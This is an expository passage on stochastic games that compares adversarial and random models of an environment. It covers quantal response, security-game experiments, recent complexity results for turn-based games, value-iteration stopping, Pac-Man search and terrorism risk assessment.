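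In longer games, the opponent learns from what it sees. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, study such games with three players and, at first, no chance. Players 1 and 2 may each see only part of the state, and player 3 sees all of it. Player 3 is on player 1's side against player 2. The question is whether

∃σ₁ ∀σ₂ ∃σ₃: the play meets the objective.

Player 1 needs a strategy such that, whatever strategy player 2 then picks, player 3 can pick one that achieves the goal. The order of these choices matters because games with hidden information are generally not determined. This order also fits one way of writing software, in which a team writes the first part of a program, an outside supplier adds a part without access to all of the program's variables, and the team then finishes the rest.

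No algorithm can always decide whether two partners with different partial views can reach a target against an opponent who sees everything. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that an algorithm exists for the question they study, for all parity objectives, if player 2 sees at least as much as player 1. The opposite case is harder. If player 1 sees everything and player 2 doesn't, an algorithm exists for reaching a target or staying safe, but the memory player 1 needs can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

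For the first case, the three-player game is reduced to a two-player game. Each state of the new game is a knowledge set, which contains the original states that fit everything player 2 has observed. Player 1 now acts for player 3 as well. Announcing player 3's moves would tell player 2 too much, so player 1 announces only what player 2 would observe after each possible move. The new knowledge set contains the states that could follow from the old one and match this observation. For example, a jammer whose detector has failed has the knowledge set {A in use, B in use}, and a successful detection reduces the set to one element.

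The result also helps with games that include a half player. Chatterjee and Doyen reduce the problem of whether player 1 can win with probability 1, using a deterministic strategy with finite memory, to a four-player game without chance in which the fourth player is an opponent who sees everything. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem when player 2 sees more than player 1 but not everything. No algorithm can solve it for parity objectives if player 1's strategy may use unlimited memory.

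The designer must know what the opponent can observe. If a jammer has a better receiver than the designer assumed, a strategy that relies on secrecy can do worse than one that doesn't.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A human opponent may see everything that matters and still choose badly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often than cheap ones. In the logit form of their model, a player chooses option x with probability

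P(x) = e^{λu(x)} / Σ_y e^{λu(y)},

where u(x) is the player's expected payoff from x, and λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose in this way and expect the others to do so too. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that such an equilibrium exists. As the errors shrink to zero, the logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

Suppose the jammer sees the channel and gets a payoff of 1 if the message is lost and 0 if it arrives. When the sender uses A, the jammer's expected payoff is 0.7 if it jams A and 0.1 if it jams B. The formula then gives these results.

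| λ | Jammer jams A when A is in use | Jammer jams B when B is in use | Delivery on A | Delivery on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0 the jammer behaves like the broken transmitter, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches that of the perfect enemy. Once the engineer estimates λ and fixes it, the probability of jamming depends only on the channel in use, so Player 2's two states become chance states and the game becomes a 1½-player game. In a longer game, the jammer's payoff may also depend on what the sender will do later. The modeller then has to fix the jamming probability in each state, rather than only λ, to get an MDP.

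This step fails if the opponent responds to the sender's whole strategy. Suppose the jammer can't see the current channel but knows how often the sender uses each one, and again has λ = 2. While the sender always uses A, the engineer observes that the jammer jams A 77% of the time. If those odds were fixed, the sender should switch to B, which would give it 0.51. But the jammer would notice the switch and start jamming B 69% of the time, so the sender would get only 0.32.

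The engineer can avoid this mistake by treating the share of messages sent on A as an action to which the jammer responds. The best share is then about 0.6. If the model of the jammer's errors is correct, this share gives 0.50, which is 0.02 more than the guaranteed 0.48. If the jammer makes no mistakes, it gives 0.42, which is 0.06 less than the guarantee.

### Experiments with human attackers

A good fit to past behaviour can make a model of this kind look better than it is. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that, without further assumptions about the errors, the equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any game that a table of payoffs can describe. The logit formula with a single positive λ is more restrictive and rules out, for instance, a jammer who sees which channel is in use and usually jams the other one. A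 more demanding test than fit is whether a defender who relies on the model does better against real people.

Researchers have run such tests with security games. A defender with too few guards to cover every target sets the probability that each one is guarded, and an attacker who has studied these probabilities picks a target. The defender uses a computer to plan, so only the human attacker makes quantal-response errors.

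*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011) tested defences against people who played the attacker in an online game modelled on airport security. It compared the leading earlier method with two new defences, one based on quantal response and the other on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. In these experiments, both new defences did better than the earlier method, and the quantal-response defence did best.

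A later method called MATCH, which uses no model of human choice, outperformed the leading method based on such a model, even when there was plenty of data to fit the model. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best target, and allows a larger loss only for a larger departure.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013) tested the question again with 547 people who played 11,102 games, and concluded that models of human behaviour are worth using after all. The two results suggest that the quality of the behavioural model matters more than the decision to use one. They don't show how such a model compares with pure worst-case play, because MATCH is less cautious than worst-case play and protects the defender most against attackers who come close to their best choice.

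A defender who relies on a behavioural model needs data from people who resemble the real attackers and face similar situations. Attackers may also learn from whether earlier attacks succeeded. The probabilities of their choices then change over time, so a half player fitted to past attacks can predict later ones poorly.

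## How hard the games are to solve

The radio game has only a few states, so a few lines of algebra are enough to find its value. Models of real systems can have millions of states, and the time a computer needs to solve them depends on who makes the choices.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length n of the input. Here the input is the full description of the game, including the digits of its probabilities. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have a polynomial-time algorithm. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

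Quasipolynomial growth, such as 2^((log n)²), and subexponential growth, such as 2^(√n), lie between polynomial and exponential growth. If n is about a million, n³ is about 10¹⁸, the quasipolynomial expression is about 10¹²⁰ and the subexponential one is about 10³⁰⁸. A quasipolynomial algorithm can therefore be a great theoretical advance but useless in practice.

For the goal of reaching a target, the general results as of December 2026 are as follows.

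| Model | Finding the value |
|---|---|
| 2-player game, turn-based, no chance | Time proportional to the number of arrows |
| 1½-player game (MDP) | Polynomial time |
| 2½-player game, turn-based | Polynomial time, since November 2026 |
| Concurrent game | Comparing the value with a given fraction is in PSPACE |

### One decision-maker

The optimality equation of an MDP sets each state's value to the largest of several sums. The largest of several numbers is also the smallest number that is at least as big as all of them, so a linear program can find the values. It makes the sum of all the x_s as small as possible, subject to

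- x_s = 1 if s is a target state, and x_s ≥ 0 otherwise;
- x_s ≥ Σ_t δ(s, α, t) · x_t for every other state s and every action α available there.

For the task with a safe and a risky procedure, the constraints are x ≥ 0.3 + 0.6x and x ≥ 0.5. The first requires x to be at least 0.75, so the program finds the same value as before.

Discounted MDPs can be solved with a similar linear program. Ye (2023) credits it to de Ghellinck, D'Epenoux and Manne, who each published in 1960. The ellipsoid and interior-point methods, developed later, made the running time polynomial.

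These methods are only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, even if the problem has no more variables or constraints. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published such an algorithm for all linear programs, so it covers these MDPs too.

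### Adding an opponent

Without chance, an opponent makes little difference to how much computation a reachability problem takes. An algorithm marks the target states, then repeatedly marks every player-1 state with at least one arrow to a marked state and every player-2 state whose arrows all lead to marked states, until there is nothing left to mark. Player 1 can force a win from exactly the marked states.

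Reachability is hard only when a game has both an opponent and chance. The linear program no longer works, because the value of a player-2 state is the smallest value among its options. The constraints would require it to be at most each of those values, so the program would have to maximise it while minimising the player-1 values. Minimising the sum of all the values would set the player-2 values to zero.

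The question of whether player 1 can guarantee a given probability of winning is in both NP and coNP, because each player has an optimal strategy with one fixed move per state. If the answer is yes, player 1's strategy serves as the proof, since fixing it turns the game into an MDP for player 2, and a computer can check the worst case in polynomial time. Player 2's strategy serves as the proof in the same way if the answer is no. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, but for more than thirty years after Condon's 1992 paper nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for this one.

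Strategy iteration uses the same idea to search for the best list. It starts with any list for player 1, finds player 2's best reply by solving an MDP, and then changes player 1's move wherever another move would do better given the resulting values. In the turn-based radio game with retries, a sender who starts with channel B has a value of x = 0.2 + 0.4x, so x = 1/3. At that value, using A would give 0.3 + 0.35 × 1/3, or about 0.42, so the sender switches to A. The value rises to about 0.46. B would now give only about 0.38, so the search ends.

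Every change improves the list, so the search always ends, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (2010) that the search is fast for discounted payoffs if the discount factor β is fixed. They built on Ye's result for MDPs, in which the bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − β). That factor is 10 for β = 0.9 and a million for β = 0.999999. A discounted game may need a β exponentially close to 1 to give the right strategies for an undiscounted one, so the result didn't settle the reachability problem.

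### A shrinking box

The first quasipolynomial algorithms for these games appeared in October 2026. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) treats the value equations as a function f that turns one list of guessed values into another. The true values are a fixed point of f, a list x* with f(x*) = x*.

The function is a contraction if, for some γ above zero, applying it to any two lists multiplies the largest difference between their matching entries by at most 1 − γ. The function in the optimality equation for discounted payoffs is a contraction, with β in place of 1 − γ. The function for a reachability game becomes a contraction if the game stops with a small probability γ at every step, but γ may have to be exponentially small to leave the answer almost unchanged.

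Applying f repeatedly leads to the fixed point, but the standard bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/γ, which is more than 10³⁰ when γ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm instead maintains a box that always contains the solution. The box has one dimension per state, running from a lower to an upper limit on that state's value. In each round, the algorithm moves one of the two limits in each dimension inward by an eighth of the distance between them, so every side shrinks to 7/8 of its length. After 104 rounds, sides that began at length 1 are shorter than one millionth.

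The difficulty is choosing which limit to move. With a single state, the algorithm could test the midpoint m, because the solution is above m if f(m) is. With many states, f(m) can move one state's guess away from its true value because the guesses for the other states are wrong. But it always moves the guess with the largest error closer to its true value, because f is a contraction and so shrinks the largest error.

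The algorithm doesn't know which state that is. It divides the states into two halves by the lengths of their sides, and solves a smaller problem for each half with the other half's values fixed at the centre of the box. Combining the two solutions shows which limits are unsafe to move, but only where the solution to the full problem is extremely close to a limit. A majority vote over many such tests extends this to solutions within an eighth of the side's length of a limit. If the solution is further from both limits, the algorithm may move either one.

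For d states and a permitted error of ε, the total number of operations is at most

(log 1/(γε))^(C log² d),

where C is a constant. If 1/γ and 1/ε have polynomially many digits, the bound is quasipolynomial in d. The value of a turn-based reachability game is a fraction with a limited number of digits, so a close enough approximation also identifies it exactly. The best earlier bound for the same fixed-point problem, which Feodorov and Haslebacher had proved in 2026, had roughly √d in the exponent where this one has log d.

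At the same time, OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, with and without chance. The payoff in these games is the long-run average reward. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, an unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts. One preprint, dated 5 October, gives an algorithm that finds the states of a turn-based stochastic game from which player 1 can guarantee an average reward of at least zero. The algorithm takes 2^(O((log L)²)) steps on an input of length L, where O hides a constant factor.

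That algorithm also solves reachability games. If play stays in the target state once it gets there, and each step there earns a reward of 1 while all other steps earn 0, the average reward is 1 on plays that reach the target and 0 on the rest. To check whether the sender can guarantee reaching the target with probability at least 0.3, the modeller subtracts 0.3 from every reward and checks whether the sender can guarantee an expected average of at least zero.

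Soleymani and Farina explain that OpenAI's algorithms use a property of games called monotonicity, which means raising the guessed value of one state never lowers the computed value of another. Their own algorithm doesn't need this property, so it applies to contractions that don't come from games.

### From quasipolynomial to polynomial

The quasipolynomial bounds were out of date within two months. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that a polynomial-time method for approximating these fixed points would also give polynomial-time solutions to simple stochastic games and to turn-based stochastic games with parity and mean-payoff objectives. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that such a method exists, as a step towards a different result. They adapt it from OpenAI's paper on linear programming. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture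 Is False and Other Big News* (2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games "with perfect information" among the results of that November.

The method relies on the same observation about the state with the largest error. It tests one list of values after another and records only whether f raises or lowers each value. It also keeps a very large pool of hypothetical "experts", each a guess at the values of a few states. It gives more weight to experts that fit these results and uses the weights to choose the next list. The proof shows that the final list must be close to the solution, although the algorithm never identifies which results were reliable.

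The bound on the number of tests grows with d⁶⁰, which is 10⁶⁰ for a game with ten states. The result therefore shows which complexity class the problem belongs to, but it doesn't give a practical way to solve it.

### Games with few chance states

Lu and colleagues' main result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of chance states. It returns exact values and an optimal list of moves for each player. It takes N^(O(2^k)) operations, where N is the size of the graph, regardless of how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

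The algorithm removes one chance state at a time by replacing it with a final state of unknown value x. In the radio game, for example, it can replace the retry draw that follows a failed attempt. Against a hostile jammer who sees the channel, an attempt is then worth 0.3 + 0.7x. The draw allows another attempt half the time, so x should equal ½(0.3 + 0.7x). A guess of 0.20 for x gives 0.22, so it is too low, and a guess of 0.25 gives about 0.24, so it is too high. The correct value is about 0.23.

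Lu and colleagues find x exactly by running the algorithm for the game with one fewer chance state and leaving x as a symbol. Whenever the algorithm has to compare two expressions containing x, they calculate the value of x that would make them equal, solve the smaller game with that value, and check whether the value is too high or too low. One run can make as many comparisons as it has steps, and each comparison may require another full run. Every extra chance state therefore roughly squares the running time, which is why the exponent contains 2^k.

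The running time of this algorithm depends heavily on the amount of chance in the game. In theory, chance no longer separates easy games from hard ones, since all turn-based games are now in P, but it can still matter in practice. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen for reachability games in which every chance state is a fair coin toss. Its running time is proportional to k · 2^k · (k log k + n), where k is the number of coin-toss states and n is the total number of states. For a game with 1,000 states, that expression is about 10 million with 10 coin-toss states and more than 10¹⁹ with 50.

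### When both players choose at once

The function f is also a contraction for concurrent games with discounted payoffs. Evaluating f means solving one matrix game per state, so the new fixed-point method approximates the values in polynomial time. Exact values are harder to find because they may be irrational, such as 2 − √2 in the game of hide-or-run with darkness.

Even comparing such a value with a fraction can be difficult. Suppose that chance first picks one of k copies of that game, and that darkness falls with probability dᵢ in copy i. The value of copy i is 1/(1 + √dᵢ), which equals (1 − √dᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ). If chance picks copy i with probability proportional to 1 − dᵢ, the value of the whole game is

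(k − Σ √dᵢ) / Σ (1 − dᵢ).

Deciding whether the value of a concurrent reachability game is above a given fraction is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. The sum and the number may agree to many decimal places, and for decades nobody could prove that polynomially many places are always enough to compare them. The game problem is in PSPACE because it can be written as a statement about real numbers that a computer can check with polynomial memory.

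Strategies can also require extremely small probabilities. Suppose player 1 has to pass ten hills on the way home. At each hill, the players play hide-or-run, except that player 1 returns to the first hill if player 1 hides and player 2 waits. The other safe outcomes lead to the next hill. Player 1 wants a memoryless strategy that succeeds with probability 0.99.

- At the tenth hill, player 1 can run with probability of at most 0.01, because player 2 might throw only there.
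- At the ninth, player 2 might throw and then wait at the tenth, where player 1 gets home only one time in a hundred. The risk at the ninth hill has to be about a hundredth of that chance, or 0.0001.
- At the eighth, player 2 might throw and then wait twice. Player 1 then gets past the last two hills with probability 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the risk must be about 10⁻⁸.

The exponent doubles with each earlier hill, and at the first hill the probability of running is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If player 2 always waits, player 1 needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ trips from the first hill on average, but the value of the game is still 1. Researchers call the need for such small probabilities doubly exponential patience. It is also why value iteration can need a doubly exponential number of rounds. Earlier work cited in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that approximating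 these values is in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P, NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE.

### Knowing when to stop

Most software for these games uses value iteration despite its poor worst case. For example, a player who needs 50 heads in a row and starts again after every tail will succeed with probability 1, but needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ tosses on average. Value iteration computes the chance of success within n moves, so it needs a similar number of rounds. A linear program for the same problem has about 50 unknowns.

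Value iteration can also progress so slowly that a program stops it far from the correct value. Suppose that at each step a message reaches its destination with probability 0.0005, disappears with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it eventually arrives is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0005 after one round. A program that stops when a round changes the result by less than 0.001 will stop there and report 0.0005.

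Choosing a smaller threshold reduces the error, but the error can still be much larger than the threshold. In this example, the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. For a discounted game, the contraction guarantees that the error is at most β/(1 − β) times the last change. Games without a discount have no such general factor.

A more reliable method also calculates a second, upper sequence, which starts at 1 for every state except those that cannot reach the target. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. In the message example, the lower sequence after n rounds is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ and the upper one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ, so the gap falls below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds.

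The upper sequence can get stuck if play can go round in circles. In an earlier example, player 1 could gamble on a 0.5 chance or pass the move to player 2, who could pass it back. If the upper values of both states start at 1, every update leaves them at 1, although the true value is 0.5. In an MDP, the program can avoid this by merging states among which the player can move freely forever, since they all have the same value. In a turn-based game, such states may have different values because the opponent controls some of the moves. The program instead looks for groups of states in which play can circle, and lowers their upper values to the value of the best exit player 1 can use. In the example, that exit is the gamble, so the upper value falls to 0.5 at once.

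### What the software can handle

Each round of value iteration for a turn-based game goes through each arrow once, so games with millions of states, such as the seven-household electricity model, can be solved. Rounds take longer in a concurrent game because a matrix game has to be solved at every state. But the number of states doesn't predict the running time well, because the running time also depends on how many rounds the values take to settle and how many moves the players have. In He and Parker's tests, for example, the slowest model had about a third as many states as an Aloha model that took less than a minute.

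The polynomial bounds are all in terms of the number of states, but engineers describe systems by their components, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. The electricity model has more than 1,000 times as many states with seven households as with two. A system of 20 components with 10 states each can have 10²⁰ combined states, too many to list even for an MDP. For such a system, the modeller has to merge states or leave out detail before running any of these algorithms.

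## When it is justified to treat an environment as random

A modeller who treats the environment as a half player needs reasons that concern the environment itself or the decision that depends on the model. It is not enough that an MDP is easier to solve than a game with an opponent.

### Arguments for a half player

If the environment is modelled as an adversary, player 1 often has no winning strategy. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that has to arrange blocks on a table while a person can move the same blocks. If the person gets one move for every robot move, they can undo everything the robot does, so no plan guarantees that the robot will finish. The same problem arises with a communication link that may drop every message. Worst-case analysis can't help a sender choose between a link that usually loses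 one message in a hundred and one that usually loses half, because the worst-case probability of delivery is 0 on both.

But if a rival really wants to stop the robot, the unhelpful answer that no guarantee exists is correct. Adding probabilities to the model only hides that. Treating the environment as random therefore requires a separate reason to think that nobody is trying to make player 1 fail. Even then, the modeller can make a weaker assumption than known probabilities, such as that the person eventually stops interfering or that the loss rate lies within some range.

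Acting on a model that assumes a hostile environment can also be expensive. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) list common objections to game theory, none of which they consider decisive. One is that game theory makes people pay for protection against the most damaging thing an opponent could do, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating than that.

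A second argument is that people can often measure how frequently each outcome occurs, and a model that treats the environment as an adversary ignores this information. How useful the information is depends on how often the decision recurs. In *Games 5*, a set of lecture notes on artificial intelligence, Fleck recommends chance nodes to someone who plays repeatedly and has some idea of the odds. Someone who plays once and must avoid a loss might choose the option with the best worst case.

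But measured frequencies describe what happened under the old plan. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an invented record of two types of attack to show how misleading those frequencies can be.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
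| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with B as with A. Attack A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers nearly always used it, an example of Simpson's paradox. A defender who has only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A, hoping to push attackers towards B, which seems to fail nine times in ten. If everyone switched to B and each group kept its success rate with B, about 49% of attacks would succeed, compared with 29% before.

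An engineer can often avoid the trap by experiment, for example by using channel A one week and channel B the next and counting the losses on each. A defender can't run such an experiment with terrorist attacks.

The strongest argument for a half player is that most faults don't respond to anyone's plan. Even Brown and Cox, who reject probabilistic models of terrorists, consider such models appropriate for earthquakes and tornadoes. A fault can depend on what player 1 does without anyone intending it, as when heavy use wears out a disk or constant retries congest a network. A half player can still model these faults, because its probabilities may depend on the current state and action, but the modeller has to include the wear or congestion in the state.

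### Arguments against

The most serious objection is that an attacker adapts. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard, then carries out the one in the middle. Any ranking the experts produce is therefore wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might choose whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, including one drawn at random.

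These attackers need to know the ranking, and many real attackers don't know it. An insurer can treat burglaries as random because burglars don't read its tables. When attackers do watch, the analyst can still use probabilities that depend on what the attackers see.

Faults that don't react to anyone's actions can still occur together. Suppose a site has two links, each of which is down on 10% of days. If the failures were independent, both links would be down on 1% of days, or about four days a year. Now suppose storms knock out both links on 5% of days, and on other days each link fails independently about 5.3% of the time. Both links would then be down on about 19 days a year, but each would still be down on 10% of days, so the difference could not be detected from either link's records alone.

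The modeller can account for storms by adding the weather to the state, and can detect a common cause by comparing the two links' records day by day. These methods work only for common causes that have already occurred or that somebody has thought of.

Odds can also drift. A sender who keeps trying almost surely succeeds if the odds stay the same, but suppose that the link is wearing out, and successive attempts succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is then

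3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

Even if every attempt has some chance of success, a sender who retries forever can have a probability of one half of never succeeding, because the chance can shrink with each attempt. If the engineer can show that the chance never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, the sender eventually succeeds with probability 1.

Past data can make a drifting environment look predictable. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes an evaluation of a US system that was meant to forecast political crises with 80% accuracy. Simple models that relied on recent events and a few unchanging facts, such as whether a country has mountains, came close to that target. But a model that only projects the recent past misses the start and end of every conflict, the events its users most need to foresee.

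Finally, winning with probability 1 doesn't rule out a disastrous run. If the model is right, an endless run of losses has probability 0, but long finite runs do happen. On a link that loses one message in ten, six losses in a row have a probability of one in a million, so a network that sends a million messages a day should expect about one such run every day. If that run delays a fire alarm, the alarm may arrive too late to help, even though it would almost surely arrive eventually.

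A designer can avoid this by setting a deadline and calculating the probability of missing it. If even a tiny probability is unacceptable, the requirement has to hold on every possible play, as it does for the commuter who keeps a bicycle in reserve. The designer then needs a fallback that works however the random events turn out, and many systems have none.

### Would the behaviour change if the strategy were known?

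The environment can therefore be treated as a half player if revealing player 1's strategy to it, or to whoever controls it, would not change its behavior. Static meets this test, but a jammer does not because it would respond to the strategy.

Before treating an environment as random, it is safer to ask whether its odds would change if the strategy changed, for whatever reason, than to ask only whether they would change if the strategy were known. Insects exposed to the same insecticide every year become resistant to it without knowing the farmer's plan. Similarly, a quiet side road fills up once a navigation service sends enough drivers down it.

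Whether it is justified to treat an environment as random depends on the time span. Burglars may learn over several years how to defeat a new lock, but someone deciding whether to lock the door tonight can take the burglary rate as fixed. It also depends on what the other side can find out. An attacker who would adapt but can't observe the plan may behave like a half player for a while, but the designer then has to consider what happens if the attacker learns the plan.

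An experiment can wrongly suggest that an environment does not react to the system. If an engineer alternates between channels and the jamming stays the same, the jammer may not be reacting, or it may be waiting for an important message before it reacts. For rare events, an experiment may not be possible.

An environment can respond to a system's plan without being hostile. For example, a person who holds a door open for a robot is reacting to the robot's plan, but a designer who treated that person as an adversary would send the robot by a longer route. If the environment's behaviour would change with the plan, the modeller knows only that a half player with fixed probabilities is the wrong model, and still has to find out what the other party wants.

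The test also doesn't determine the probabilities. Even if an environment never responds to anyone, its probabilities may be unknown or badly estimated.

### Pac-Man against two kinds of ghost

An introductory artificial intelligence course at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate the harm a wrong assumption can do. In the game, Pac-Man has to clear a maze of dots while avoiding ghosts. One program plays Pac-Man using minimax search, which looks several moves ahead and assumes that the ghost will always make the move that is worst for Pac-Man. Another uses expectimax search, which assumes that the ghost moves at random and averages over its moves. Each program plays five games against a ghost that hunts Pac-Man and five against a ghost that moves at random.

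| | Hostile ghost | Random ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man expects a hostile ghost (minimax) | Won 5 of 5, average score 483 | Won 5 of 5, average score 493 |
| Pac-Man expects a random ghost (expectimax) | Won 1 of 5, average score −303 | Won 5 of 5, average score 503 |

Against each kind of ghost, the Pac-Man program designed for that kind scores higher. Using the program designed for a hostile ghost against a random one lowers the score by only 10 points, while the reverse mistake lowers it by 786 points and loses four of the five games. The hostile ghost did this much damage even though it played imperfectly, searching only two levels ahead while Pac-Man searched four.

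If h is the probability that the ghost is hostile, the cautious program scores 493 − 10h on average and the confident one 503 − 806h. These averages are equal when h is about 0.013. Pac-Man should therefore assume a random ghost only if the chance of a hostile one is below about 1.3%.

With so few games, the 10-point difference could easily be luck, so the exact threshold means little. Losing four games out of five is harder to explain by luck.

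In other games, caution is a greater disadvantage. When the sender and the second party in the radio example choose at the same time, the cautious mixture delivers with probability 0.48, whether the second party is a hostile jammer or a broken transmitter that picks a channel with even odds. Always using A delivers with probability 0.6 against the transmitter and 0.3 against a jammer that expects it. The sender should therefore always use A unless the probability h that the second party is hostile is above 40%. A designer who isn't sure whether an environment is hostile or random can calculate this threshold before estimating h. Often the threshold will be so high or so low that a rough estimate is enough.

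### A robot that shares a table with a person

Muvvala and colleagues argue that people who work near a robot are neither enemies nor chance processes. Treating them as enemies makes the robot too pessimistic, while treating them as random ignores that they have aims of their own. Their paper instead models the interaction as a turn-based 2½-player game, in which the robot is player 1 and the person is player 2. Whether the robot's actions succeed is random. In their example, a grasp fails one time in ten.

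A hostile person can still undo every step. Earlier methods avoided this problem by limiting the person to a fixed number of interventions, such as 30. Muvvala and colleagues object that after the thirtieth intervention, the robot would act as though the person would never interfere again, although somebody who has interfered 30 times will probably do so again.

In one version of the model, the person has a 5% chance in every state of permanently ceasing to interfere with the robot. On average the person stops after 20 states, and the chance that they are still interfering after 90 is below 1%. Once the person stops, the robot can win by finishing the task, repeating any grasp that fails.

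The person in the model is hostile when choosing which block to move, but stops at random. The robot's guarantee would disappear if the person could choose when to stop, since someone who wanted to annoy the robot might well carry on. The fixed 5% stopping rate also has a milder form of the fault that Muvvala and colleagues found in the fixed limit. After 90 interventions, the robot still expects the person to stop at the same rate, despite good evidence that this person is more persistent than the model assumes.

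In the tests, the software took 21 seconds to find a strategy for the game in which the two sides alternate, with three objects, 13 locations and 393,800 states. The version with the 5% chance has 401,720 states and took 75 seconds. Five objects and nine locations give about 2.3 million states, which took 11 minutes. With a tenth location, the program that builds the model ran out of memory. A new way of loading models into PRISM-games made building them about 100 times as fast.

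Muvvala and colleagues also had a real robot play tic-tac-toe against a person. In the model, either player's marker may land in a neighbouring cell by mistake. A robot told to maximise its own chance of winning started in the middle and later preferred cells with few empty neighbours, where it was less likely to miss. A robot told to minimise the person's chance of winning left empty cells around the person's best move, so that the person was more likely to miss. To plan this way, the robot needs a model that includes both chance misplacements and an opponent who picks the best cell, which an MDP lacks.

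The study argues against the two simpler kinds of model but doesn't compare all three in play against people. It does show that software can solve the mixed model for small tasks. Muvvala and colleagues say the mixed model's main advantage is that it needs fewer assumptions, though it may also be more accurate.

### Probabilities for terrorists' choices

One dispute over treating an opponent as random concerned bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release each of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, which divides an attack into successive steps and assigns a probability to every branch. Experts supplied these probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

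A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment at the department's request. In 2008 it advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its flaws. The committee called it "a fundamental problem" to represent terrorists' decisions only as random variables, as one might for natural disasters. The experts had based their probabilities on past events, while a terrorist looks for weaknesses in the current defences. The committee also found mathematical and statistical errors, so its verdict didn't depend only on the treatment of terrorists.

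The committee wanted the probability of each choice to be an output of the analysis rather than an input. One model it proposed is a turn-based game with three stages. The defender invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the best response, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments have made available.

Some members of the committee repeated its criticisms in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). One of them, Gregory Parnell, also took part in a study that compared the two approaches. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, he concluded that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them.

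In 2010, Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks. Brown and Cox quote them as saying that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, in terrorism as in natural hazards and engineered systems. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack.

This argument is partly right. An analyst can be as unsure about an enemy's choice as about the weather, and a probability can express either kind of doubt. But a half player's probabilities have to stay the same when a player's plan changes. The probability of an attack on a port, given today's defences, may be a reasonable basis for a bet, but the defender can't use it to predict what would happen if the defences moved.

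Brown and Cox use an example with two possible attacks to illustrate another difficulty. At first, everyone believes that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence against it, 200,000 if the defender has split the budget between the two attacks, and 100,000 if the defender has concentrated on that attack. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the obvious prediction is that the attacker will choose B, and the obvious defence is to concentrate on B.

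The attacker, however, may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. It would then carry out B with probability 0.6 and otherwise try A. Concentrating the budget on B would save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting it would save 576,000. The same assumptions give the expected number of deaths in three situations.

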